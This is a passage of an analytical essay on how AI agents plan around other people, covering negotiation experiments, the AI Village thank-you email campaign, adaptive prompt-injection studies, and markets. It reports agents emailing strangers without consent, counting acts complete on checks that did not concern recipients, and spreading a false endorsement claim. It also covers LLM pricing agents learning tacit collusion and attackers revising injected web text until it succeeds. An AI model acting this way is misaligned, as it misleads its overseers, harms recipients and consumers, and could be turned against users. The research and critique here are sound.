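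People did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This comparison is weak evidence that people were indifferent, because a standard test would have detected a difference only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus.

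Anthropic describes the experiment as a pilot with self-selected participants and says it did not make the market especially competitive. The participants were colleagues spending gift money, and one told the agent that it was important to seem nice and not be "a haggler". The experiment cannot show how such agents would do against a company that wanted to exploit them, or whether Opus did better than Haiku by predicting what its partners would do. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking $60 and attracting several bidders, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35. A higher opening price and some competition could explain that difference without any model of the buyer. The study also had no independent standard for a good bargain, so it compares the two models only with each other.

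### Bargaining against a known equilibrium

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides such a standard. In its game, a buyer and a seller negotiate an order quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller 30 to make, and the buyer can resell it for 60. Average demand is equally likely to be 80 or 40 units, and only the buyer knows which. The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both know how much each side loses from delay.

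An earlier paper had worked out the game's perfect Bayesian equilibrium when the seller makes the first offer, and Liang and Xu derived a version for when the buyer does. In such an equilibrium, each side's policy is a best response from every point in the game onward, and each side uses Bayes' rule to learn from the other's offers. A buyer who makes the first offer reveals demand through the order size. If the seller begins, a buyer with high demand accepts the first offer, and one with low demand makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

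The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The table covers the 2,160 in the main experiment, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

| Models | Rounds | Share of possible joint profit | Share after counting the cost of delay | Deals in which one side accepted a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
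| Baseline | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | None |

The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time. Nearly all the deals at a loss involved two older models that do not reason before answering.

The sellers' opening offers look much like nominal-outcome planning, although Liang and Xu do not use the term. Sellers who moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly the average of the two demand levels. But with these prices, the order that maximizes joint profit is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. The paper's figures imply that settling on 60 would lose about 17% of the possible joint profit at high demand and 38% at low demand. The average might come from a mixture of large and small offers, but Liang and Xu also take it as a sign that sellers started from expected demand instead of designing an offer to find out which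 kind of buyer they faced.

Starting that way did little harm to the final contracts, because the agents replanned. It was harmful only if delay was, which depends on the setting. A round between two programs takes seconds, and Liang and Xu describe their delay costs as a stress test, not an estimate of real ones. If a purchase can wait a few minutes, the flagship models' 98.9% is the relevant figure, and a crude opening offer is good enough.

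The equilibrium predicted the division of profit poorly. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13%, but models playing the buyer got 40.2%. When delay hurt the seller more, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 91%, but they got 70.9%. All nine models split the profit more equally than the equilibrium predicted.

The split of the profit also depended on who the partner was. When flagship models from different companies negotiated, Google's Gemini-3-Pro got 66.7% of the profit as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got only 27.3% as a seller. Gemini's results as a buyer were also the furthest from the equilibrium, because it demanded more than its equilibrium share and its partners often conceded. A planner that assumed equilibrium play would have missed the chance to get more than that share.

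One of the experiments bears on Coase's problem. Both agents in a negotiation knew how patient each was supposed to be, but the person deploying an agent could choose what to tell it. When the seller's real cost of delay was 30% a round, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if their instructions set it at 10%. In effect, the owner had committed to being patient by delegating the decision. However, the other agent received the false figure as a fact and had no reason to doubt it. A buyer in a real negotiation knows that a seller's claim to be in no hurry may be a bluff.

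### Knowing what the partner wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model bargains better when it knows its partner's preferences. Two agents negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, color, warranty and delivery date. Each agent had a private weight for every term. In some conditions, an agent also received its partner's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible.

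Such a list should be valuable. A seller who learns that the buyer badly wants an extended warranty, for example, can offer one in return for a higher price. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition and scored the results from 0, the worst deal an agent could accept, to 1, its ideal.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
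| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance. Even so, the list did not give the seller the expected advantage.

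The agents had noticed the information. The researchers used another language model to extract beliefs about the partner from the agents' written reasoning. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of an informed buyer's statements about the seller's priorities were correct. But when agents conceded something they thought their partner wanted, they usually gained nothing on their own priorities in the same offer. Sellers often gave up their preferred model or interior without getting a higher price in return. The final price depended heavily on the first price anyone mentioned and only weakly on how much either side cared about price.

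Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to state, before every offer, what they would give and what they wanted in exchange. This did not bring the deals closer to an efficient bargain. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, but that may be noise, because the share for uninformed agents without this requirement was 13% in one experiment and 5% in another with the same setup.

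The car sellers learned what their partners wanted but, unlike Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's tiger agents, did not use that knowledge to plan several moves ahead. The main experiment used only Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated it with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Earlier work that Cosentino and colleagues cite found that language models could exploit private information when price was the only issue, so the difficulty may lie in coordinating many terms.

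### When the partner needs a model

The two-price example suggests a check that none of these studies states. A planner can ask whether its partner would prefer the fallback plan to the one proposed. Suppose two colleagues both want to meet soon, and one proposes Tuesday. The other gains nothing by falsely claiming to be busy, so a refusal is good evidence of a real conflict, and the first can propose Wednesday. But the buyer who faces a price of 50 would rather pay the fallback price of 25, and so has a reason to refuse the first offer.

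Cheap renegotiation is therefore an advantage when interests are shared, but can be a disadvantage when they conflict. If a payoff one round later counts for a fraction d of its present value, the buyer accepts 50 in spite of the coming cut only if

v ≥ (50 − 25d)/(1 − d).

With d = 0.5, buyers who value the item at 75 or more accept at once. When d is 2/3 or higher, no buyer does, except that a buyer with v = 100 is indifferent at exactly 2/3. Competition has the same effect as impatience. Even with d = 0.9, some buyers will accept 50 if the chance that somebody else buys the item between rounds exceeds about 26%. This may be one reason simple haggling worked well in Project Deal, where several agents could bid for the same item.

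Whether modeling the partner is worth the effort also depends on the stakes. It is hardly worthwhile for a $12 item that the seller wants to get rid of anyway. It is worth more when the same buyer will return many times, like the partner in the prisoner's dilemma who copied the planner's last move.

When a plan does need a model of the partner, game theory can show how much each improvement is worth. In the two-round example, understanding the buyer raises revenue from 16.9 to 23.3, and commitment adds another 1.7. With 50 rounds, it adds 13. The seller does best by committing to a fixed price, whereas the airport police commit to odds and draw a new schedule every day.

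Sometimes the planner can change the rules so it no longer has to predict what anyone will do. In an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding the item's true value to them, whatever the others do. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two language models in this kind of auction, with 30 trials each. One model bid its true value every time. The other did so in only 3.3% of trials, although its bids were close. In every trial, the item still went to the bidder who valued it most.

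Rules can't always stop private information from blocking profitable trades. *Bargaining with incomplete information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2002) surveys the subject. In the standard example, from the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983), a seller's cost and a buyer's value are both private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Without an outside subsidy, even the best rules allow no trade when the value exceeds the cost by less than 25. The supply-chain equilibrium could come so close to full efficiency because both sides knew from the start that a profitable deal existed.

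Game theory helps least when a negotiation has many equilibria. The figures for Coase's problem depend on a last round, from which the seller can reason backward. Without a last round, buyers may expect the price to stay high until the seller first cuts it, and then to collapse. That expectation can deter the seller from cutting. Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere proved in 1989 that the seller's equilibrium revenue can then be anything from zero to the full monopoly profit. The result applies when buyers' values can be arbitrarily close to the seller's cost and offers follow each other quickly, so a longer version of the two-price example could end almost anywhere between 0 and 25.

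A simpler game has the same difficulty. Two people each write down how much of $100 they want, and get it only if the two demands add up to $100 or less. Any split of the full $100 that gives both people something is an equilibrium, from $1 and $99 to $99 and $1. A planner who demands $50 because an even split is an equilibrium gets nothing if its partner demands $60. To choose well, the planner needs evidence about the people it is likely to meet. If 70% of them demand $50 and the rest demand $60, demanding $50 earns $35 on average, while demanding $40 earns $40 for certain.

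## Email: recipients who take a message differently than planned

In December 2025, the same month as Anthropic's market, agents in another experiment, instructed to do acts of kindness, sent hundreds of emails to thank people. Unlike the people whose agents haggled in the market, the recipients had not volunteered to take part. Several were annoyed, and one was furious.

### A week of thank-you emails

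The experiment was the AI Village, which the non-profit Sage has run since April 2025. Language models from several companies each control a computer with an email account and work on a new goal every week or so. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) gives the organizers' instructions for the week of December 22, along with a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that may contain errors. The organizers asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could. An act counted only if the agents got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it.

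Many of the agents chose to send thank-you emails to programmers and educators. Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 on the first day and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24. By Christmas Day the count of completed acts had reached 157, but the summary includes only one confirmed positive response, from the owner of a chair-caning business.

In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) used the project's logs to reconstruct one of these acts. Opus reported at 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day that it had found an address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Six minutes later it marked the act complete, having checked that it had clicked "send", that Gmail had confirmed the sending, and that its sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. None of these checks concerned Pike. He published the email with an obscene reply and wrote, "I can't remember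 the last time I was this angry."

Two other programmers complained to the agents directly. Dan Abramov asked Opus to tell the whole village that spamming people is not kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote "Stop." The summary dates both complaints to 18:10 on Christmas Day, but Opus emailed van Rossum at 18:28, according to Willison's logs, so the agents probably read the complaints on December 26. That day Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. They stopped, wrote a guide to kindness based on consent, and built a web form where people could ask for help.

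The agents used nominal-outcome planning without the replanning. They assumed that each email would please its recipient, and they counted the act once they had sent the email. GPT-5.2 politely told some recipients that no reply was needed. Pleased and annoyed recipients could then both be expected to stay silent, so the agents had little chance of noticing that anything had gone wrong.

### What the organizers could have foreseen

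Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained false claims, but the agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen reached anyone. One charity, Heifer International, politely declined to use a tool the agents had made. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the refusal as an endorsement, and other agents were soon telling people that Heifer had adopted the tool.

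Binksmith told Willison that the organizers should probably have changed the agents' instructions at that point, and that people reacted more negatively to the Christmas emails than the organizers would have predicted. Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that such events could have been foreseen, but that it is hard to predict how severe a failure will be or what form it will take. In Little and Thiébaux's terms, the organizers could have listed the outcomes but not given their probabilities.

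### When an annoyed recipient is a dead end

None of the accounts applies the test to these emails, so doing so is an interpretation. Whether the test gives a warning depends on how the goal is written. Taken literally, the goal was to collect as many appreciated acts as possible. An angry programmer does not stop the agents from thanking somebody else, so there is no dead end, and the problem is not probabilistically interesting.

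The organizers presumably also wanted the agents not to harass anyone. If that is part of the goal, a badly received email is a dead end because nobody can unsend it. An apology may help, but it doesn't restore the recipient's time or remove a public complaint. All three conditions then hold. The agents could write to strangers or help people who had asked, the choice affected the risk of a bad reaction, and either option could have led to an act that someone appreciated.

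The structural half of the test is enough for this warning, because any email to a stranger could cause resentment, whether the probability is 1% or 20%, and the agents had other work they could do. According to Tekofsky, they also spent part of the week answering viewers' requests and giving technical support.

The same rule is too strict to apply to every action. Even a requested favor can go wrong, so an agent that refused every action that could have an irreversible bad outcome would never send an email. It needs some idea of the odds to decide which emails are worth sending.

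### Three hundred small risks

In an invented example, an agent writes to 300 people, each of whom has a 1% chance of complaining. The most likely result of each email is that nobody complains, so a planner that keeps only the most likely outcome treats all 300 as safe. But if the reactions are independent, the chance of at least one complaint is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Real reactions are unlikely to be independent. Recipients may share an attitude that the agent doesn't know about. Suppose there is a 90% chance that thank-you notes from an AI offend nobody, and a 10% chance that they offend enough people for each recipient to complain with probability 0.1. One public complaint may also change how other people read the message. Suppose recipients read it one at a time, and each complains with probability 0.01 until somebody has complained, and with probability 0.05 after that.

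| How the reactions are related | Chance of at least one complaint | Average number of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 3 |
| Shared attitude | 10% | 3 |
| One complaint encourages others | 95% | 11 |

The first email has a 1% chance of causing a complaint in all three cases, so the agent can't use that figure to work out which case it is in. If recipients share an attitude, the agent will probably get no complaints, but if it gets any it can expect about 30. If each complaint makes others more likely, the chance of the first one stays the same, because no earlier complaint has raised it. An agent that has to avoid every complaint can therefore ignore this effect, but an agent that cares about the total number has to account for it.

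The agent could restore fixed odds by adding "somebody has complained in public" to the state, as a planner can add the partner's last move in the prisoner's dilemma. It would still need to know how much a complaint changes the odds, and it would have to look outside its own inbox for complaints like Pike's, which was on a social network.

It is hard to say whether the complaints in December owed more to a shared attitude or to one complaint leading to another. Rich Hickey, who created the language Clojure, received a similar email from Haiku and published an open letter, *Thanks AI!*, in which he also blamed AI companies for harming education, the environment and entry-level jobs. He doesn't mention Pike in the letter, and someone with those grievances might well have complained anyway. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, nevertheless welcomed the letter as "corroborating"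 Pike. The reaction was different at an education organization that had received a thank-you email from GPT-5.2. A member of its community described the email with curiosity on its forum, OEG Connect, and later recommended Willison's investigation as "an interesting follow up". A shared attitude seems at least as likely an explanation, although a handful of public reactions can't settle the question.

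Better wording would probably not have helped much. Hickey objected that the email expressed "an emotion unfelt", and Willison thinks thank-you notes from AI systems can't feel meaningful. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) suggests that Pike might find a tribute less offensive if a human had been involved. If so, the same words can have different effects depending on how the sender chose whom to thank. This violates the test's assumption that the odds do not depend on the planner's policy, even though the recipients are not opponents trying to outguess anyone.

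The odds also depend on what other senders do. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler and Maiberg, 2026) describes how agents on the platform iLands emailed strangers to offer odd jobs or ask for money. Jeff Sebo, who studies the ethics of AI, received about 40 such emails in a week. The platform's founder apologized and said a review had found no central instruction behind them. An agent that sends one polite email may be right that one email does little harm, but it cannot know the effect of its own without knowing about the others the recipient gets.

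The effect may reach people who have nothing to do with AI agents. In *Laying it on thick*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) argues that mass emails that AI tailors to each recipient make it harder for sincere people to write to strangers. The investor Paul Graham, quoted by Willison (2026), says he has never knowingly finished an email "signed by a human but written by AI". The Village's emails carried the model's name and a notice that the sender was an AI system, so Graham's charge of deception does not apply to them.

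### Correspondents who help and correspondents who mislead

Some recipients help repair a mistake. On the second day of the thank-you campaign, Binksmith told the agent running DeepSeek's model that something it had made worked only on its own computer, and another person sent it detailed feedback. With people like these, an agent can send its best guess and fix whatever they point out, just as it can replan after dropping a block. Abramov also helped by complaining privately, explaining the problem, and asking Opus to pass the complaint on.

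Most recipients didn't answer. An agent can treat recipients' reactions as chance events with unknown odds, as long as it accounts for possible links between them. More data about ordinary recipients will usually improve its estimates.

Some people write to an agent to mislead it. In a prompt injection, a sender hides instructions in a message or web page so that an agent reading it will act against its user's wishes. The result may be a dead end, since an agent that has sent private data to a stranger cannot get it back. Developers often test agents on a fixed collection of such texts and report what share succeed. But a sender who sees an attempt fail can change it, so the measured rate may not last.

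*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much revising hostile texts helps an attacker against seven models that browse the web. Most of the original texts came from real websites. Without revision, the texts succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could revise a text after each failure, for up to 64 attempts, the rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%, averaging 78.79%.

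Some of this increase may come from the number of attempts alone. If attempts were independent, a 0.49% chance of success per attempt would become 27% over 64 attempts, and a 4% chance would become 93% (this calculation is not in the paper). Attempts on the same task are probably far from independent, because a text that fails against a model once will often fail again, so revising the text is likely to matter too. The practical result for a planner is similar either way. Unlike in the five-state problem, where the opponent could block every retry by the planner, the opponent here does the retrying and may need to succeed only once.

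Other tests found a similar pattern. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defenses that rarely failed against fixed texts failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the fixed tests used 420 cases and the adaptive tests used 40 chosen because they were vulnerable. All the tests used a small model. NIST, the US standards institute, found earlier that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor but did far worse against new attacks designed for it.

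A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that a defense is safe. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defense against prompt injection and limits its claims to texts fixed in advance. The researchers also tried an adaptive method, but for most combinations of model and defense it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They treat this as a failure of the search and call robustness to adaptive attacks an open question. A published failure rate, like the government's forecasts of terrorist attacks, describes opponents who have not yet responded to it.

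Treating every correspondent as hostile would be unfair to the helpful ones. When Chen and colleagues asked general-purpose models to spot hostile web pages, the highest-scoring one, GPT-6 Astra, also flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. If one message in 100 were hostile and the same rates applied to email, more than nine in ten flagged messages would be harmless. Some models also followed hostile instructions while carrying out a task, even though they recognized the same instructions as hostile when asked to look for them.

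### Asking first

The simplest remedy for unwanted email is to let recipients decide whether to be contacted. The agents' web form does this, since people use it only if they want something, and so does the rule that agents may write only to people who have written first. Emailing strangers to ask whether they would like an email doesn't solve the problem, because the question is itself unsolicited.

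An agent that follows this rule does not need to model the recipient or estimate probabilities, because the request shows that the recipient wants the message. However, the agent never reaches people who would have enjoyed a message but would not have asked for one. This drawback seems small in the Village, because only confirmed appreciation counted under the instructions, and the emails to strangers had produced very little of it.

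Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the agents now need human approval before contacting people, but not before replying to people who contacted them. That exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent spam, but it offers no protection against people who want to mislead an agent and are willing to write first. An agent with access to private data would therefore need some other limit on what it can put in a reply.

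### Drafting for approval

Under the Village's approval system, an agent submits a message and its intended recipient, and a person decides whether the message would provide substantial value to that recipient. Binksmith says the organizers introduced the system because agents often overestimated that value or did not consider it. Willison had argued for something similar, saying that a human should decide whether to take up a stranger's time.

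If a person must approve each email before an agent sends it, mistakes can be fixed before they become irreversible. *AgentPhishing* (2026), a test of email agents, counts an unsafe draft reply as a failure, along with clicking a link or giving away information. That is reasonable for measuring an agent's judgment, but a person who reads every draft can still delete an unsafe one.

This remedy still requires someone to predict how recipients will react, but now the approver does it. Suppose an approver catches nine out of ten emails that would cause a complaint. In the example with 300 independent recipients, the chance of at least one complaint falls from 95% to about 26%. But an approver who misjudges an attitude that many recipients share will let all the bad emails through. The Village's organizers might have made this mistake in December, since they too expected people to react less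 negatively. Reading 300 drafts also takes a lot of work, and an approver who gets bored will catch fewer mistakes.

### Sending a few before sending many

An agent can also send a small batch of emails, wait, and continue only if nobody complains. This saves it from having to predict what recipients will think, but it must still recognize a bad reaction and assume that later recipients will react like the first ones.

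A small trial is much better at detecting an attitude that recipients share than at detecting rare, independent complaints. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of recipients would complain, the agent would need to send about 300 emails without a complaint, which is the entire batch. In the example where recipients might all be inclined to take offense, if they were, a trial of 20 emails would produce at least one complaint 88% of the time. Stopping if the trial produced a complaint would reduce the average number of complaints in that case from 30 to about 5.

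The Village's agents could have treated the 35 emails that Opus and Haiku sent on the first day as a trial. Few recipients had replied by the next day, but the agents went on to send more. A proper trial would have asked recipients whether they minded and given them more than a night to answer, especially in Christmas week. It would also have included people like those the agents planned to write to later. A trial that leaves out famous recipients can miss the most damaging reaction, because a complaint from Pike reaches thousands of programmers, while a little-known blogger's may stay private.

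Against hostile senders, a trial has the same limit as a test on fixed messages. It can show that an agent handles the messages people have sent so far, but a sender who wants to mislead the agent can wait until the trial is over or use its results to write a more misleading message.

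## Markets: when a trader can treat everyone else as chance

A person who sells ten shares of a large company changes almost nothing about the market, whereas one public complaint can change how other people read an agent's emails. Economists call such a seller a price-taker, meaning a trader whose orders are too small to affect the price. Thousands of other people determine that price, each with their own aims, but none has a reason to find out what this seller is planning. The seller can therefore treat their combined behavior as chance and apply Little and Thiébaux's test unchanged.

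In an invented example, a family has $10,000 and needs at least that much for tuition in a year. A share fund will turn the money into $12,000 with probability 0.7 and $8,000 with probability 0.3, while a bank account will keep it at $10,000. A nominal-outcome planner that maximizes money assumes the fund will yield $12,000 and buys it, so three times in ten the family can't pay. All three conditions of the test hold, because either choice can cover the tuition and only the fund risks a dead end. The family may have misjudged the 0.7, but buying the fund won't change the true probability.

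A crowd can also be easier to predict than any of its members. Suppose 10,000 traders each buy or sell one share at the toss of a coin. If the tosses are independent, the gap between purchases and sales will typically be about 100 shares, or 1% of the orders. If 1,000 of the traders instead follow the same AI model, and so all buy or all sell, the typical gap rises to about 1,000 shares. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that learning agents may make the same errors if they run the same model or were trained on similar data. Ordinary investors have begun to use such agents. Hong (2026), in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*, reports that Scalable Capital is introducing a service that lets customers trade through AI assistants.

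The family can still treat shared errors as chance, and an MDP can include them as larger price swings. But the family may underestimate those swings if it estimates them from years when people made their own decisions. It also can't assume that AI traders will behave like human ones on average. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested language models in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post offers, and found that prices didn't get as close to the competitive level as they do when people trade.

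### A fund that has to sell

A large trader's orders move the price, but that alone doesn't rule out an MDP, because the transition function T can include their effect. Suppose a price starts at 100, each unit sold lowers it by 1, each unit bought raises it by 1, and every trade is priced at the average of the starting and ending prices. A fund that sells one unit receives 99.50, while a fund that sells 20 units pushes the price down to 80 and receives an average of 90 a unit, or 1,800 in all. A planner with good records of such sales can predict that total.

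The prediction fails if somebody else knows the fund is about to sell. A rival that owns 5 units can sell them first and buy them back afterwards.

| Trade | Price before | Price after | Average price | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival sells 5 | 100 | 95 | 97.50 | Rival receives 487.50 |
| Fund sells 20 | 95 | 75 | 85 | Fund receives 1,700 |
| Rival buys 5 | 75 | 80 | 77.50 | Rival pays 387.50 |

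The rival ends up with the same 5 units and an extra 100, which is what the fund loses. More generally, if the fund sells n units and the rival sells r units first, the rival gains nr. If selling and buying back also costs the rival 2 per unit in fees, its gain is (n − 2)r. The rival loses money when n is 1, so it has no reason to sell ahead of a very small seller.

A large fund can protect itself by being unpredictable. Suppose the fund has a 5% chance of selling each day, and a rival that sells first has to buy its units back the same day. The rival then expects to lose 1 per unit (0.05 × 20 − 2 = −1), so it stays out. The airport police drew a new schedule every day for the same reason. But a fund that has to repay a lender tomorrow can't choose its selling date at random.

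Suppose this fund goes bankrupt unless it raises 1,750, and a private buyer offers 1,760 for all 20 units. A planner that relies on records of earlier sales estimates that the market will bring in 1,800. By that estimate, neither option can lead to a dead end, so the planner classifies the problem as not probabilistically interesting and selects the market. If the rival is waiting, the fund gets 1,700 and goes bankrupt. Replanning can't help, because by then the fund has nothing left to sell.

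### Predators and competition among them

*Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models this behavior in a market with two kinds of trader. Long-term investors, such as pension funds, are price-takers who buy more as the price falls but do not try to predict it. A few large traders try to predict the price, and they know when one of them is in financial trouble and has to sell. In the main version of the model, the other large traders cannot start selling before the victim does, so they sell at the same time and at the same speed.

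In one of the paper's examples, two large traders hold 8 shares each, and neither may hold more than 10. The price starts at 116 and moves by 1 for each share they sell or buy. When one trader (the victim) has to sell, the other (the predator) also sells all 8 of its shares, which drives the price down to 100. The predator then buys 10 shares, and the price recovers to 110. The victim receives 108 a share on average. If the predator had waited for the sale to finish and then bought 2 shares, the victim would have received 112 a share, or 32 more in total. The predator gains the same 32 by not waiting. These last figures are not in the paper but follow from its numbers.

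While both are selling, the price falls by 2 for every share the victim sells, twice as much as when the victim sells alone. Brunnermeier and Pedersen warn that a trader who uses normal times to estimate the cost of selling may therefore underestimate it in a crisis. Their real examples are mostly anecdotal, including press reports that banks sold the same assets as Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund, when it was in trouble in 1998.

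Competition among predators protects the victim, because each wants to buy back before the others do. Brunnermeier and Pedersen give an example in which a third of the large traders must sell and the total number of shares is fixed. Their formulas imply that with two predators, the price falls about 3.3 below its final level before recovering, while with 18 it falls only about 0.3 below. If the other large traders have enough unused capacity, they don't prey at all and start buying immediately. A fund in trouble can therefore treat the others almost as an ordinary crowd if many of them have money to spare, but it can't learn from its own past sales whether they do.

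### Patterns that fade once traders know about them

An investor too small to attract predatory traders can still lose money by learning the same thing from past data as everyone else. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 characteristics of companies, such as size or recent share returns, that academic papers had found to predict returns. For most of these predictors, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks expected to do best and selling short the fifth expected to do worst (selling borrowed shares to profit if the price falls). They then compared these returns across three periods, using data up to 2013.

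| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

When they compared each predictor with its own earlier returns, the decline was 26% before publication and 58% after it.

The main rival explanation is chance. Researchers who search enough data will find some patterns that aren't real, and journals tend to publish the ones that look strongest. But a pattern that was only luck should disappear as soon as the original sample ends, whereas most investors can't act on a paper until it comes out. Some traders may have seen early drafts, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% decline before publication as an upper limit on the effect of chance. That leaves at least 32 percentage points to be explained by trading by people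 who had learned of the pattern.

Other evidence supports this. After publication, investors traded the relevant stocks more and sold short more of those predicted to do badly. Returns also fell less where the stocks were expensive or risky to trade. It is hard to see why luck would produce these patterns. Predictors with the highest original returns declined most, but luck could also explain that, since the luckiest findings look best at first.

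Later studies agree on the size of the decline but not on its cause. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) examined 72 such patterns and found that returns relative to risk fell by about half after publication. Recently published patterns declined more than older ones, which may mean that researchers had been searching harder for publishable patterns. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) reports that returns were down about 25% three years after the original sample ended, 40% after five years and 50% after ten. The effect of luck in the original sample should have disappeared within months, so the paper attributes most of the decline, 38 of the 50 percentage points, to a real fall in expected returns.

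*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) found that predictors with a risk-based explanation declined by as much as 79% after publication in one estimate, more than other predictors did. Some economists had reason to expect these predictors to last, because investors should keep demanding an extra return for extra risk even when everyone knows about that return.

Cheaper and faster trading may have caused part of the decline even without academic papers. According to *What Useful Alphas?* (2026), the median pattern earned about 0.48% a month up to 2005 but only 0.19% since then, and 0.07% among large companies. McLean and Pontiff's result still held after an adjustment for a general trend over time, so publication probably had a separate effect.

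Either way, a planner that learned from the original samples would overestimate its returns. If trading cost 0.3% a month (an invented figure), it would expect to earn 0.28% a month after costs, but after publication it would lose about 0.04%. Unlike in the fund's case, no single investor's policy changes the odds here, so the test's fourth assumption is a good approximation for each investor. The third assumption fails because the odds change as more people learn of the pattern. A small investor can allow for this without modeling any particular opponent, by giving recent data more weight and assuming that a published pattern will return less than half as much as it did in the original study.

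### Sellers that learn to charge high prices

A shop with one competitor cannot count on many rivals' choices averaging out. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment in which competing programs set prices by Q-learning. Each program kept a running estimate of how profitable each price was in each situation, and usually picked the price with the highest estimate. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually raised them again.

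Language models can do something similar without a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents saw both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds and were told to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating. The study used two versions of the instructions across 42 runs, and prices were above the competitive level with both versions. Prices were lower with the version that mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. With the other version, the firms' combined profit was close to what a monopolist would have earned.

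When the researchers also replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. This is good evidence that the agents kept prices high partly because they expected retaliation. There is also some evidence from real businesses. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarizes a study of German gas stations, which found that profit margins rose when both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

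Suppose a planner joins such a market with a complete record of past prices. The record may not show whether the rival would respond if the planner cut its price, because perhaps no seller has tried it. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested for such a response by copying a running simulation, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and comparing the other seller's behavior in the two versions.

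They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals and then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. One agent had trained against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that kept undercutting it unless a price war stopped the undercutting. The table shows one training run of each kind, with profits measured against those from one round of ordinary competition.

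| Rival in training | Price with its copy | Profit | Response to a 10% cut | Result for the seller that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the agent's last price | Twice cost | 1.50 | None | Gains 0.39 |
| Kept undercutting | Twice cost | 1.49 | Matches it in full | Loses 0.18 |

The two pairs produce almost identical records, so a planner could not learn from any amount of their past data whether to cut its price. The planner that had always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma faced the same problem. Only four of the nine agents that trained against the undercutting rival enforced high prices when paired with their copies, so that training does not reliably produce the result in the second row, but one such pair is enough to make the record ambiguous.

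Tran and Yu also ran GPT-5.2 in a version of Fish and colleagues' experiment. The model matched a 10% price cut in full, but prices were close to a monopolist's in only two of eight sessions, and average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues had reported that their findings held for the same model. Tran and Yu's sessions were shorter, and in two of them prices were still falling after 100 rounds, so session length may partly explain the different results. The disagreement is a reason not to assume that any particular pair of language models will keep prices high.

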